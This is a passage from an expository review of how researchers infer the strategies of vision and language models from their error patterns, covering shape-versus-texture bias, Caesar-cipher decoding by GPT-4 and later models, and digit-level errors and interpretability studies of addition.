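The two ResNet-50 rows show how much training matters. With modern training, the same architecture kept more than twice as much accuracy when local shape was disrupted. (Some modern recipes blank out parts of the training pictures, which may have prepared the network for shuffled ones.) According to Burgert and colleagues, *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) traced the bias mainly to the training objective and to data augmentation (altering training pictures, for example by blurring them), and less to architecture. The subject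 of the pictures matters too. ResNet-50 relied more on texture when Burgert and colleagues trained it on satellite and aerial images, and more on colour when they trained it on medical images.

### How the original study answers the objections

Geirhos and colleagues anticipated some of these complaints in their 2018 paper. As a control, they told ten new participants to ignore the textures, and the answers were almost the same as under neutral instructions. Another ten were told to ignore the shapes and choose the texture, but still showed a substantial shape bias. Silhouette icons are unlikely to have such a strong effect by themselves. Repeating the conflict test with written names instead of icons would settle whether they do.

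In another control, Geirhos and colleagues filled one object's silhouette with another object's texture and left the background white. People still preferred shape, but the networks' preference for texture weakened, which suggests that the textured background had contributed to it. The researchers found these pictures harder to interpret but thought the results largely agreed with the main finding.

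Part of the dispute is about what "texture" means. Geirhos and colleagues defined a texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, and said that it can contain small shapes, as the photograph of many bottles does. Some of what Burgert and colleagues call local shape would count as texture under this definition. Both studies are compatible with a network that recognises an object from small details and makes little use of how those details are arranged.

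One can test that description by keeping the details and changing only their arrangement. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces. For instance, the pieces show a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A model scores a point only if it names both correctly, so random guessing would score below 2%.

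ResNet-50 scored about 17%. Stylized training greatly raised networks' shape bias but made little or no difference to this score, so the networks in the 2018 study may have learned to use outlines without learning much about how an object's parts are arranged. One of the original results fits this explanation. Blur was the only distortion that harmed the stylized network more than the ordinary one, and Geirhos and colleagues suggested that the stylized network relied on sharp edges.

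Doshi and colleagues also intervened inside DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from pictures without labels and scored 61%. When they let each patch of a picture use information only from its near neighbours, the score dropped sharply, especially if they did this in the middle layers. When they let each patch use information only from distant patches, the score changed little. These results support what the model's behaviour suggested, that it recognises these objects by combining information from across the picture.

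### What the ratio leaves out

One problem with shape bias is that it doesn't show how often a network recognises either cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network that names the shape on 8% of pictures and the texture on 2% has the same shape bias, 80%, as one that scores 80% and 20%. The ratio can also rise because a network has become worse at recognising texture. When they stored a network's numbers at lower and lower precision, its accuracy fell and its shape bias rose. Someone looking only at shape bias would have thought the damage had made the network more human-like.

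The list of permitted answers also affects the measured shape bias. When any ImageNet category was allowed, the CNNs tested classified an average of 4% of the cue-conflict pictures by shape and 21% by texture. When the answers were restricted to a short list, the figures were 20% and 30%. Shape bias is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers. Calculated from these averages, it is 16% with all the categories and 40% with the short list, for the same networks and pictures.

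Many of the pictures are also hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in a sample. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures. In some pictures, though, the shape had disappeared, as with a keyboard covered in elephant skin.

Kim and colleagues' replacement test shows shape and texture in separate pictures and scores each by how high the right answer ranks among all the network's guesses. On this test, a basic ResNet-50 had a nearly even texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the original pictures. However, the shape pictures come from categories such as clocks and hourglasses, and the texture pictures from others such as strawberries and brain coral, so the balance between the two scores may partly reflect which categories are easier. They also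 judge the test partly by whether it gives the results they expected from each kind of training, which is weak evidence that it measures the right thing.

### Newer models

The 2018 figures come from old networks, and later models vary widely. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues tested vision-language models on the original pictures in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024). When the models chose from a list of categories, their shape bias ranged from about 53% to 74%. Changing only the wording of the prompt moved shape bias as low as 49% and as high as 72%, with little effect on accuracy. The models could evidently use both cues, and the prompt partly determined which one they used.

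The commercial models in that study, including GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, are several generations behind current ones. Athreya and Malladi tested much newer commercial models, but only on silhouettes, so their results do not show whether those models would favor shape over texture.

Training with language seems to help. In the feature-suppression table, CLIP, which learned from pictures and their captions, is the model closest to people. In Doshi's anagram test, a transformer trained with labels scored 24% and one of the same size trained with captions scored 78%, although both were right on about 75% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. The best models in that test approached human scores. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard vision models still mostly followed texture on a small cue-conflict set, and adding language during training shifted them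 towards shape.

An average can hide differences between objects. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), the balance between shape and texture choices varied greatly across objects. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) calculates shape bias for each category and reports the median, which keeps a few unusual categories from dominating the result.

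Shape bias can change substantially without any training. Wolff and colleagues, whose blurred pictures brought OpenCLIP's errors closer to people's, found that blurring the cue-conflict pictures also raised its shape bias from 60% to 96%, equal to the human average. Shrinking the pictures to 64 by 64 pixels, instead of blurring them, raised it to 91%. Imagen, the image generator that shrinks its input in this way, had scored 99%.

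Blurring removed fine texture and left OpenCLIP with little except shape to use. It cannot have given the model a new strategy for recognising objects, because the weights stayed the same. If people also miss fine texture when a picture appears only briefly, the texture cue in the original comparison was weaker for them than for the networks, and some of the gap between 22% and 96% may come from what each observer could see. Felix Wichmann and Wieland Brendel co-wrote both the 2018 paper and this one, which still presents the texture preference as a sign that people and networks probably use different strategies.

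### Designing a conflict test

A manipulation may alter more than the intended cue. Style transfer replaces a cat's fur, but it also changes the colours, covers the background and sometimes hides the cat. Shuffling the pieces of a picture breaks up the shape and adds edges that were never there. Researchers who test whether a game-playing agent chooses objects by colour or by shape have to watch for the same problem.

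Some precautions take little effort. An experimenter can first check that people and models recognise each cue when it appears alone, and can report how often a system chose each cue and how often it chose neither. It also helps to create the conflict by a second, unrelated method, such as the filled silhouettes, because the two methods are unlikely to share side effects.

It also helps to apply the manipulation to pictures whose cues agree, such as the 80 that the 2018 analysis left out. A bicycle repainted with bicycle texture has been through the same process as the cat with elephant skin, but its shape and texture both indicate a bicycle. If a network fails to recognise it, the repainting itself has made the picture harder to recognise, and the network's answers to the other pictures are weaker evidence about which cue it relies on more.

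## Decoding shift ciphers: accuracy curves predicted by rival strategies

A strategy's signature can also be the curve it predicts for accuracy as an experimenter varies a task in small steps. Shift ciphers suit this well. The writer replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. With a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW, and the reader decodes FDW by moving each letter back three places.

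*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) used these ciphers to study how language models solve a problem when prompted to write out their steps (chain-of-thought prompting). Some of the 25 possible shifts are far more common than others. A shift of 13, which people on internet forums use to hide spoilers and puzzle answers, is over 100 times as common in internet text as a shift of 12, according to *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues). The two shifts take almost the same amount of work to decode, so a large difference in accuracy between them would suggest that the training data caused it.

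### The predicted curves

A system that followed exact rules would decode every shift perfectly, and its accuracy would be a flat line at 100%. Suppose instead that the system moves through the alphabet one letter at a time, and that each step has a small chance e of going wrong. If every letter takes k steps, the chance of getting a seven-letter word right is

(1 − e)^(7k)

Accuracy therefore falls as the shift grows. But a system could also move in whichever direction is shorter, undoing a shift of 25 by going 1 place forward instead of 25 places back. The accuracy curve would then be U-shaped, with its lowest point at 13. Memorization predicts a spike at 13, because that shift appears most often in a model's training data. The percentages below assume that 1% of steps go wrong.

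| Strategy | Shift 1 | Shift 12 | Shift 13 | Shift 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Noisy steps, backward only | 93% | 43% | 40% | 17% |
| Noisy steps, shorter way | 93% | 43% | 40% | 93% |
| Memorization | Some success | Very low | Highest | Very low |

A system might also favour answers that are likely regardless of the ciphertext, a strategy Prabhakar and colleagues call probabilistic reasoning. It would then decode likely words more accurately than unlikely ones at the same shift.

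Two of the predictions, the spike at shift 13 and the gap between likely and unlikely sentences, were made with earlier results already known, so the stepping curves were the newer test. McCoy and colleagues had derived the spike and the gap from how language models learn, which is mostly by predicting the next word of internet text, and had found both in ciphers. GPT-4 did well at shift 13 and badly at 12, and it decoded 51% of likely sentences but only 13% of unlikely ones.

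### What GPT-4 did

Prabhakar and colleagues built seven-letter strings that GPT-4's tokenizer splits into exactly two tokens, so that differences in tokenization would not affect the comparison. They used an older model, GPT-2, to score how likely each string was, and sorted the strings by score into five bands, from words such as "mariner" down to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". They then tested GPT-4 on 100 strings from each band at all 25 shifts.

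The experiment compared four prompts. The first gave an example and asked for the answer without any steps. The second had the model decode one letter at a time. The third had it convert each letter to a number, subtract the shift and convert the result back to a letter. The fourth posed the same arithmetic using lists of numbers instead of letters.

GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts when it answered without intermediate steps. When it worked letter by letter, it averaged 32%, and its accuracy curve combined several of the predictions. Accuracy fell as the shift grew, recovered at shifts between 20 and 25, and jumped at 13, where GPT-4 decoded 70% of the most likely strings and 26% of the least likely. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B showed similar trends.

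GPT-4 was nearly perfect on the lists of numbers, so it could do the subtraction. The number task is a useful baseline, but it removes the alphabet, the familiar cipher and any tendency to write a real word all at once. The prompt that converted letters to numbers is an intermediate case because it supplied each letter's position. GPT-4 did better with it than with letter-by-letter decoding, but the spike at 13 remained.

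### Written letters and final answers

GPT-4 wrote down each decoded letter before giving the whole word, so the researchers could check whether the letters matched the word. Sometimes they didn't. For example, a model might write S, T, A, Z and then answer STAY. The table gives counts out of 100 strings, calculated from the paper's results for two shifts.

| Shift and strings | Written letters all correct | Final answer correct | Correct answer after wrong letters |
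|---|---|---|---|
| 4, likely | 26 | 53 | 34 |
| 4, unlikely | 21 | 8 | 1 |
| 13, likely | 16 | 70 | 55 |
| 13, unlikely | 16 | 26 | 19 |

At shift 13, GPT-4 wrote the letters correctly equally often for likely and unlikely strings. The whole difference between 70 and 26 arose when it combined the letters into a word. This is good evidence that the preference for likely words acts mainly at this final step, where it can correct errors in the chain or introduce new ones.

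The 19 in the last row needs another explanation, since a preference for likely words would hardly turn wrong letters into the right nonsense. At shift 4 this happened once. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 has a second route at shift 13, straight from the coded text to the answer, which it learned from seeing that cipher so often. It cannot have memorized the nonsense strings themselves, so what it memorized is presumably closer to a table of letter pairs. (These two shifts may not be typical. Over the full range, the paper reports that final answers were generally less accurate than the written letters, which is true of only one row here.)

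The written letters still mattered. When the researchers had GPT-4 replace each decoded letter with an asterisk, accuracy dropped to about what it was without steps. Mistakes in the worked example made little difference to accuracy.

The wrong letters also support the idea that GPT-4 could go either way round the alphabet. With a shift of 20, CAT becomes WUN, and the shorter way to decode it is to move each letter 6 places forward. A model that moves them 6 places backward gets QOH. At shifts 20 to 23, GPT-4's letters clustered at the right answer and at the one produced by going the wrong way, whereas miscounting alone would have put most letters one or two places out.

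Some of the spike in accuracy at shift 13, compared with 12 and 14, could come from symmetry instead of memorization. Shifting 13 letters forward or backward gives the same letter, so a model that confuses the two directions still decodes correctly. Symmetry is unlikely to explain the whole spike, because GPT-4 did well at 13 even without writing steps, when it scored zero at most other shifts. Testing an invented alphabet of 30 symbols would help separate the two explanations, because the symmetry would then occur at shift 15.

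### Why the conclusion is a mixture

None of the predicted curves fits by itself. To separate the factors, Prabhakar and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of a correct answer when the others stay the same. The regression included five factors: the likelihood of the coded text, the likelihood of the answer, how common the shift is, the size of the shift, and the number of steps in the shorter direction around the alphabet.

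The design makes most of these comparisons possible. "Mariner" and "xcbrouw" at the same shift take the same number of steps but differ in likelihood. Shifts 5 and 21 both take five steps in the shorter direction, but a system that only goes backward needs 21 steps for shift 21. Shift 13 is much more common than shift 12 but takes only one more step. Every factor except the likelihood of the coded text had a significant effect, with p below 10⁻¹⁵. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 used a noisy form of reasoning influenced by both memorization and probability.

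That p-value is weaker evidence for an effect of shift frequency than for an effect of word probability. The 12,500 answers cover only 25 shifts, and the common shifts other than 13, such as 1 and 3, are also easy. The case for memorization therefore depends heavily on shift 13, and anything else unusual about that shift would appear in the regression as an effect of frequency.

A regression also cannot show whether GPT-4 uses different strategies on different words or a single process that weighs all these influences every time. The correct answers that followed wrong letters are better evidence for separate routes.

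### What the curves leave open

Nobody outside OpenAI could count the shifts in GPT-4's training data, so *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), the earlier version of McCoy's study, used frequencies from C4, a public collection of web text, and assumed that GPT-4's data were similar. The researchers searched for phrases such as "Caesar cipher" and "rot-13" and removed false matches such as a gene named ROT2. This method counts discussions of ciphers, so it would miss a forum post written in code without a label. Shift 13 was so much more common than shift 12 that even a large counting error could leave their order unchanged. The small differences between rare shifts are less certain.

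Using GPT-2 to measure likelihood is a smaller worry. GPT-4 might rank two ordinary words differently than GPT-2 does, but it is very unlikely to assign a higher probability to "xcbrouw" than to "mariner".

A more serious rival to the stepping explanation is that the model subtracts correctly but often fails when it has to wrap around the alphabet. With a shift of 3, this affects only X, Y and Z in the original word, but with a shift of 12 it affects every letter from O onward. Accuracy would therefore fall as the shift grew, even if the model never counted letter by letter, and would recover at large shifts if the model shifted forward instead when that was shorter. Comparing letters within a single shift could distinguish the two explanations. At shift 12, noisy stepping predicts equal error rates for A and T in the original word, while the wraparound explanation predicts more errors on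 T.

Prabhakar and colleagues did not look inside the models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) did so for a related task, asking Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model was right 82% of the time for offsets of up to a year, and most of its errors came when the answer passed December. Looking inside the model showed that, although it represents months in a circle, it adds ordinary numbers, 6 + 8 = 14, and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving round the circle to the answer.

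Feucht and colleagues established this by copying activations between prompts. When they copied the relevant activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Copying in the other direction made it answer 14. They also tried this with questions the model had got wrong, such as twenty months after October. In 63% of these interventions the output was the correct sum (30 in this example), so the model had often added correctly and failed only at converting the sum to a month, which the wrong answer alone would not have shown. Llama-3.1-8B is much smaller than the models in the cipher study, and the task used months rather than letters, so GPT-4 may not work the same way. But the result makes it harder to assume that falling accuracy means the model is counting in steps.

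### Newer models

Later models make fewer errors, so there is less of an error pattern to examine. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, tested GPT-4o on 25 ordinary texts and 25 made of nonsense words. When allowed to write out its steps, GPT-4o decoded 100%, 80% and 68% of the ordinary texts at shifts 3, 6 and 9, but 28%, 40% and 32% of the nonsense texts. The gap between likely and unlikely text persisted, but accuracy declined with shift size only on the ordinary texts. Musawi and Lu suggest that GPT-4o had memorized the coded forms of real words. That is plausible at shift 3, but the gap at shift 9, a much rarer shift, fits a general preference for likely words better.

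Another prompt had GPT-4o write a table of letter pairs before answering. Its tables were almost always in a valid format, and every valid one was correct. Yet with this prompt it decoded only 10% of the ordinary texts correctly at shift 6, which shows that it could produce the rule and still fail to apply it.

OpenAI's o1 was an early reasoning model, trained to work through a long chain of thought before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that o1's accuracy on ciphers still rose from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The model did about equally well at shifts 12 and 13 when the answer was likely, but better at 13 when the answer was less likely.

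The length of o1's hidden reasoning was a second clue to its strategy. The model used far more tokens at shift 12 than at shift 13, even when its accuracy on the two was nearly identical. Psychologists use reaction times in much the same way, as with the pigeons that ordered sets of shapes.

o3-mini, a later reasoning model, made few errors on likely words. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested it at all 25 shifts on the most likely band of words from the 2024 study. With a plain step-by-step prompt, it scored between 93.6% and 98.4%, depending on how much reasoning it did. The higher score leaves 10 errors in 625 answers, too few to show whether errors depend on the shift. Because the test left out the less likely bands, it also can't show whether accuracy depends on likelihood. With a different prompt, the same model scored 24.6%, largely because it gave its answers in the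 wrong format, so that score alone might be mistaken for evidence of weak decoding.

*Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?* (Sweigart, 2026), an informal check from April 2026, has the same limitation. Three newer models, GPT-5.2 Instant, Gemini 3 Pro and a DeepSeek model, all read the one English sentence they were given in rot-13. This tested only the easiest combination, likely words at the most common shift, where every strategy in the 2024 study except noisy stepping is predicted to do well. Claude Opus 4.6 gave no answer because a safety filter stopped the chat, so the check did not test whether it could decode the sentence.

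Errors return when the texts are longer. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 move every letter of a string forward by one, without tools. The models were nearly perfect on short strings, but their accuracy dropped abruptly as the strings grew. If each letter had the same independent chance of error, a model that got 90% of 50-letter strings right would get about 66% of 200-letter strings right, because 0.9⁴ is about 0.66. Every model's accuracy fell faster than it would under that assumption, on this task and on the study's other tasks, which included addition.

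The formula for noisy stepping also treats errors as independent, so it may be too simple for these models. Hou and colleagues varied the length of the string but not the shift, and they don't settle what causes the abrupt failure. Their strings could still help to repeat the 2024 experiment on current models. At a length where a model decodes about half the strings correctly, it would make enough errors to compare all 25 shifts. Comparing its accuracy on ordinary text and nonsense of that length would show whether it still decodes likely words more accurately.

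## Adding numbers: from patterns of wrong digits to internal mechanisms

The cipher experiments examined only GPT-4's outputs. For addition, researchers have both large collections of wrong answers and studies that trace how a network computes a sum. The two rarely come from the same model. Most error counts are for large commercial models, while most internal studies use open models with a few billion parameters, so even a close match between them is indirect evidence of what causes the errors.

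### Shifted numbers and near-miss carries

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google (2026) gave six models pairs of random numbers to add, with 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits. The prompt asked for just the answer, and the models had no calculator. All six became much less accurate as the numbers got longer. The models date from 2025 or earlier and have since been replaced by newer ones, so the percentages here don't describe current performance.

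The researchers looked for two kinds of error that people also make on paper. In a *misalignment error*, one number is shifted sideways before the addition. The correct sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched the sum with one number shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time.

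A *close-carry error* is an extra or missing carry from a column that adds up to exactly 9 or 10, including anything carried into it. In 10 + 19, the units add up to 9, so nothing carries and the answer is 29. An answer that starts with 3 has an extra carry. In 11 + 19, the units add up to 10, so the answer is 30, and an answer that starts with 2 is missing a carry. The researchers checked only the first wrong digit from the left, because models write from left to right and an early mistake can cause errors in later digits.

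Misalignments and close carries together account for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. Chance would not produce shares this high. About one column in five is a close carry, so if a model's first wrong digit were one too high or too low at random, only about 10% of its errors would count as close carries. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and GPT-5's were misalignments.

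Bie and colleagues then asked whether close-carry errors are independent of one another. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, its chance of getting through n of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has an independent probability p of 2% of making an error at each close carry, it has about a 74% chance of getting 15 close carries right. The researchers chose sums with exactly 15 close carries, which are typically about 75 digits long, and set p to match each model's error rate. They counted how many close carries the model got right before its first mistake. Gemma 3 27B's results closely matched the prediction. Several other models made fewer errors at the last close carry than expected if errors were independent.

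Bie and colleagues kept the number of close carries at 15, so their test cannot show whether p stays the same in longer sums. Errors could be independent within a sum while p rises with length. That could explain the apparent conflict with Hou and colleagues' finding that accuracy on long additions falls faster than independent errors would allow.

### Changing how the digits are grouped

GPT-5 was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer splits a long number into groups of three digits from the left, which leaves a shorter group at the end unless the length is a multiple of three. GPT-4o uses the same grouping, and Claude Opus 4.1 appears to as well. In all three models, the rate of misalignment rose and fell in a three-digit cycle. The Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to tokenize each digit separately, had no such cycle.

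The size of the shift also fits this explanation. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often shifted a number by three places, the length of a full token, while the Gemini and Gemma models usually shifted it by one. But uneven tokens cannot be the only cause, because the models that tokenize each digit separately made more misalignment errors overall.

A cycle in the errors is only a correlation. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) had already changed how the digits were grouped while keeping the sums the same. They put commas in the numbers they gave to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which forced the tokenizer to group digits from the right.

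| Grouping | First number | Second number | Answer | GPT-3.5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 830 208 0 | 352 945 6 | 118 315 36 | 75.6% |
| From the right | 8 302 080 | 3 529 456 | 11 831 536 | 97.8% |

Other separators, such as # and $, worked about as well as commas. Separators that kept the left-hand grouping did not help, so the improvement didn't come from giving the model more tokens.

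GPT-3.5's errors followed a regular pattern. With ordinary grouping, GPT-3.5 was right only 8.25% of the time when the answer was longer than both numbers. In almost every failure, it wrote the first three digits correctly and got the fourth wrong. The fourth digit might be difficult because of how the answer is split into tokens. In the top row of the table, the first groups, 830 and 352, make a four-digit total, but the first token of the answer holds only three digits, so the last one has to move into the next token. The number of carries made no clear difference, although more carries would make a sum harder for a person.

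Singh and Strouse take such regular errors as a sign that the model follows a systematic procedure rather than vaguely matching sums it has seen. Their experiment shows that the grouping caused most of the errors, but it doesn't identify the procedure, and they could not look inside GPT-3.5 to find it.

### Carrying as a noisy estimate

A model that writes the leftmost digit first has to account for the carry from columns it has not yet written. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose that the model estimates this carry as a continuous quantity. They studied Qwen3-4B, an open model that writes one digit per token, on sums of three ten-digit numbers.

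The *carry potential* entering a column is the total of everything to its right, measured in units of that column. If r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the one after that, and so on, then

carry potential = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units to 11. The potential entering the hundreds column is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding it down gives the true carry, 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, so the answer begins with 6, and the full sum is 651. (The part after the decimal point, 51, is always the rest of the answer.)

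In Wen and colleagues' *noisy quantization model*, the network estimates this potential with some noise and rounds the estimate down. When the potential is 1.51, the estimate would have to be off by about half a unit to change the carry. But in 169 + 398 + 131 = 698 the potential is 1.98, so an estimate only 0.02 too high gives a carry of 2, and the network writes 7 as the first digit instead of 6.

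If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and d is the part of the potential after the decimal point, then

probability of error = Q(d/σ) + Q((1 − d)/σ)

Here Q(z) is the probability that a normal variable exceeds its mean by more than z standard deviations. The curve peaks at whole numbers and drops steeply to a flat bottom between them. It fitted Qwen3-4B's errors fairly well (R² = 0.80), with σ at about 0.05. With this much noise, the predicted error rate is 34% for a potential of 1.98, 2% for 1.90 and practically zero for 1.51.

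The fitted noise increased with the number of numbers being added, with σ rising to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. At 0.25, the predicted error rate is about 5% even in the middle of the bathtub curve.

The close carries in the Google study are the same situation with two numbers, since a column that adds up to 9 or 10 gives a potential within about 0.1 of 1. Bie and colleagues use a single error probability for all close carries, but the noisy quantization model with σ at 0.05 predicts an error 42% of the time at a potential of 0.99 and less than 4% of the time at 0.91. Sorting the frontier models' close carries by the digits that follow them would test this prediction without access to the models' internals.

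Errors near whole numbers could also come from a model that looks only one column ahead and calculates that column's carry exactly. It would fail when a carry from further right makes the next column carry too, which happens only when the potential is at or just above a whole number. Such a model would miss carries but never add false ones. Qwen3-4B made both kinds of error, which favours the noisy estimate, although a model that looked one column ahead and guessed the rest could also make both.

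### Looking for the carry inside Qwen3-4B

Wen and colleagues trained probes on the model's final-layer activations just before it wrote the fifth digit.

| What the probe had to read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The digit the model was about to write | 98.8% |
| The last digit of the column sum | 98.6% |
| The carry into the column | 96.8% |
| The correct digit | 94.9% |
| The carry potential, rounded down | 92.1% |
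| Whether the model's digit was correct | 82.4% |

Another probe read the full column sum, from 0 to 27, on a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. It was correct 89% of the time. Even if all its errors were on the model's wrong answers, it was correct on at least 78% of those. So the model had usually added the column properly, and the mistake must have come from somewhere else, most likely the carry.

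They also pushed the activations from the region for a carry of 1 towards the region for a carry of 2, which changed the digit from 4 to 5. In the examples they show, a small push flipped two mistaken answers with potentials near 2, while two correct answers further from the boundary needed a larger one. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the two regions differ in the digit the model writes as well as in the carry. The push came at the last layer, so it may simply have made the model favour 5 over 4.

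In the correction test, one probe estimated the column sum and another the carry potential. When the model's digit was inconsistent with both, allowing an error of 0.1 in the potential, the researchers replaced it with the digit the probes implied. This raised per-digit accuracy from 86.26% to 89.56%, correcting about 30% of the wrong digits and leaving 98% of the right ones unchanged.

A simpler method, which replaced the model's digit using a probe for the correct digit, reached 89.13%. The improvement therefore shows that the activations contain useful information about the answer, but it is little evidence for carry potential in particular. Estimating the carry was the weak point, as the pattern of errors had suggested. Accuracy reached 96.0% when the researchers gave the two-probe procedure the true carry and kept the probe for the column sum, but only 90.5% when they gave it the true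 column sum and kept the probe for the carry.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't found the circuit that does the addition. Probes at the final layer show what information is available to the model when it writes a digit, but not how the model computed it.

### Errors of exactly ten or a hundred

Levy and Geva (2024) also started from wrong answers to find out how a model represents numbers, in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*. They gave 5,000 sums of seven numbers, with totals below 1,000, to Llama 3 8B. Most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. For example, the correct answer to 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, and a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. When the sums had four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit.

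If the model stored each number as a single quantity with some noise, its answers would cluster around 833. Levy and Geva inferred that it stores the digits separately instead. This was surprising because Llama 3 8B reads and writes any number up to 999 as a single token, so its input doesn't separate the digits.

The sums alone don't establish this, since a missed carry would also turn 833 into 823. In a second task, which involved no carries, the model had to choose the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit, such as 121 and 171. It was wrong on 6% of pairs that differed in the units, 3% in the tens and 8% in the hundreds. Numbers hundreds apart were no easier to compare than numbers a few units apart, which is hard to explain if the model compares sizes.

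Levy and Geva then trained probes that placed each digit on a circle of ten positions, so that 9 is next to 0. These probes recovered every digit of a number about 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes for the number as a whole succeeded less than 1% of the time, and probes in most other bases did poorly.

To test whether Llama 3 8B used these circles, the researchers moved one digit halfway round its circle while the model worked on a prompt such as "375 + 0 =". Moving the tens digit should change the answer to 325. The model gave the exact intended answer in only 10% to 15% of cases, though about half of its answers were close. Intervening on the number's overall size produced the intended answer less than 1% of the time. The digit circles evidently matter, but the many failures suggest that the model has other representations of the number, or that some information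 had already moved elsewhere in the model before the intervention.

### Circles, clocks and heuristics

Other researchers began with the activations rather than the errors. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three open models represent a number as a generalized helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* illustrates the circles with the number 17, which is at position 1 on the circle of period 2, position 2 on period 5, position 7 on period 10 and position 17 on period 100.

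On a circle, adding numbers means adding their angles. One step on the circle of period 10 is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Their sum is 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 15. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add this way on every circle, a method called the Clock algorithm.

The helix was tested by running a model on a sum with a different first number, then replacing the activations for that number with the helix for the original one. In GPT-J, this raised the score of the original answer by 7.21. Inserting the original number's real activations raised it by 8.34, and inserting a polynomial curve fit raised it by 3.09. On three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, a general-purpose summary of the activations did better than the helix, so the helix is probably not the whole representation.

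The helix and Levy and Geva's digit circles are similar. Both use the same circle for the units digit. For the tens digit of 375, Levy and Geva's account puts the 7 at seven-tenths of the way round a circle of ten, while the helix puts 75 at three-quarters of the way round a circle of a hundred. Errors in the tens digit would look much the same under either account.

For addition in Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues traced the rotation to 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer's total. These neurons form groups that each handle one period. Removing them cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in the layer instead left accuracy at 86%.

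Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a different conclusion about several of the same models. They first identified the parts of Llama3-8B that matter for arithmetic. These parts alone reproduced 96% of the model's performance on problems it could solve. Individual neurons in them responded to simple patterns. One responded when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and others when the first number was even. In 226 − 68, many such neurons each add a little support for the answer 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", which is neither a general algorithm nor a memory of past sums.

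To check that the neurons had this role, they removed all those that respond to one pattern. Accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, a larger drop than on other problems.

These findings may partly describe the same neurons in different ways. A neuron that responds to even numbers is both a simple heuristic and part of a circle with period 2. But a neuron that responds to answers between 150 and 180 does not belong to a small circle, and Nikankin and colleagues think the periodic features are only part of the mechanism. Some of the remaining disagreement is about how orderly a collection of such parts must be to count as an algorithm.

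Nikankin and colleagues found that problems the model got wrong had more relevant heuristics on average, not fewer as they had expected. On those problems, the neurons implementing the heuristics gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. This helps explain why the model fails on some problems, but not why it gives one wrong digit rather than another.

### Two paths to 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a more readable approximation of the network, mapped how its features influenced one another, and checked the result by intervening in the original model. They say the method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the examples they present are the successes.

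Claude 3.5 Haiku used parallel paths. One estimated that the sum was near 92. Another computed that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining these results gives 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

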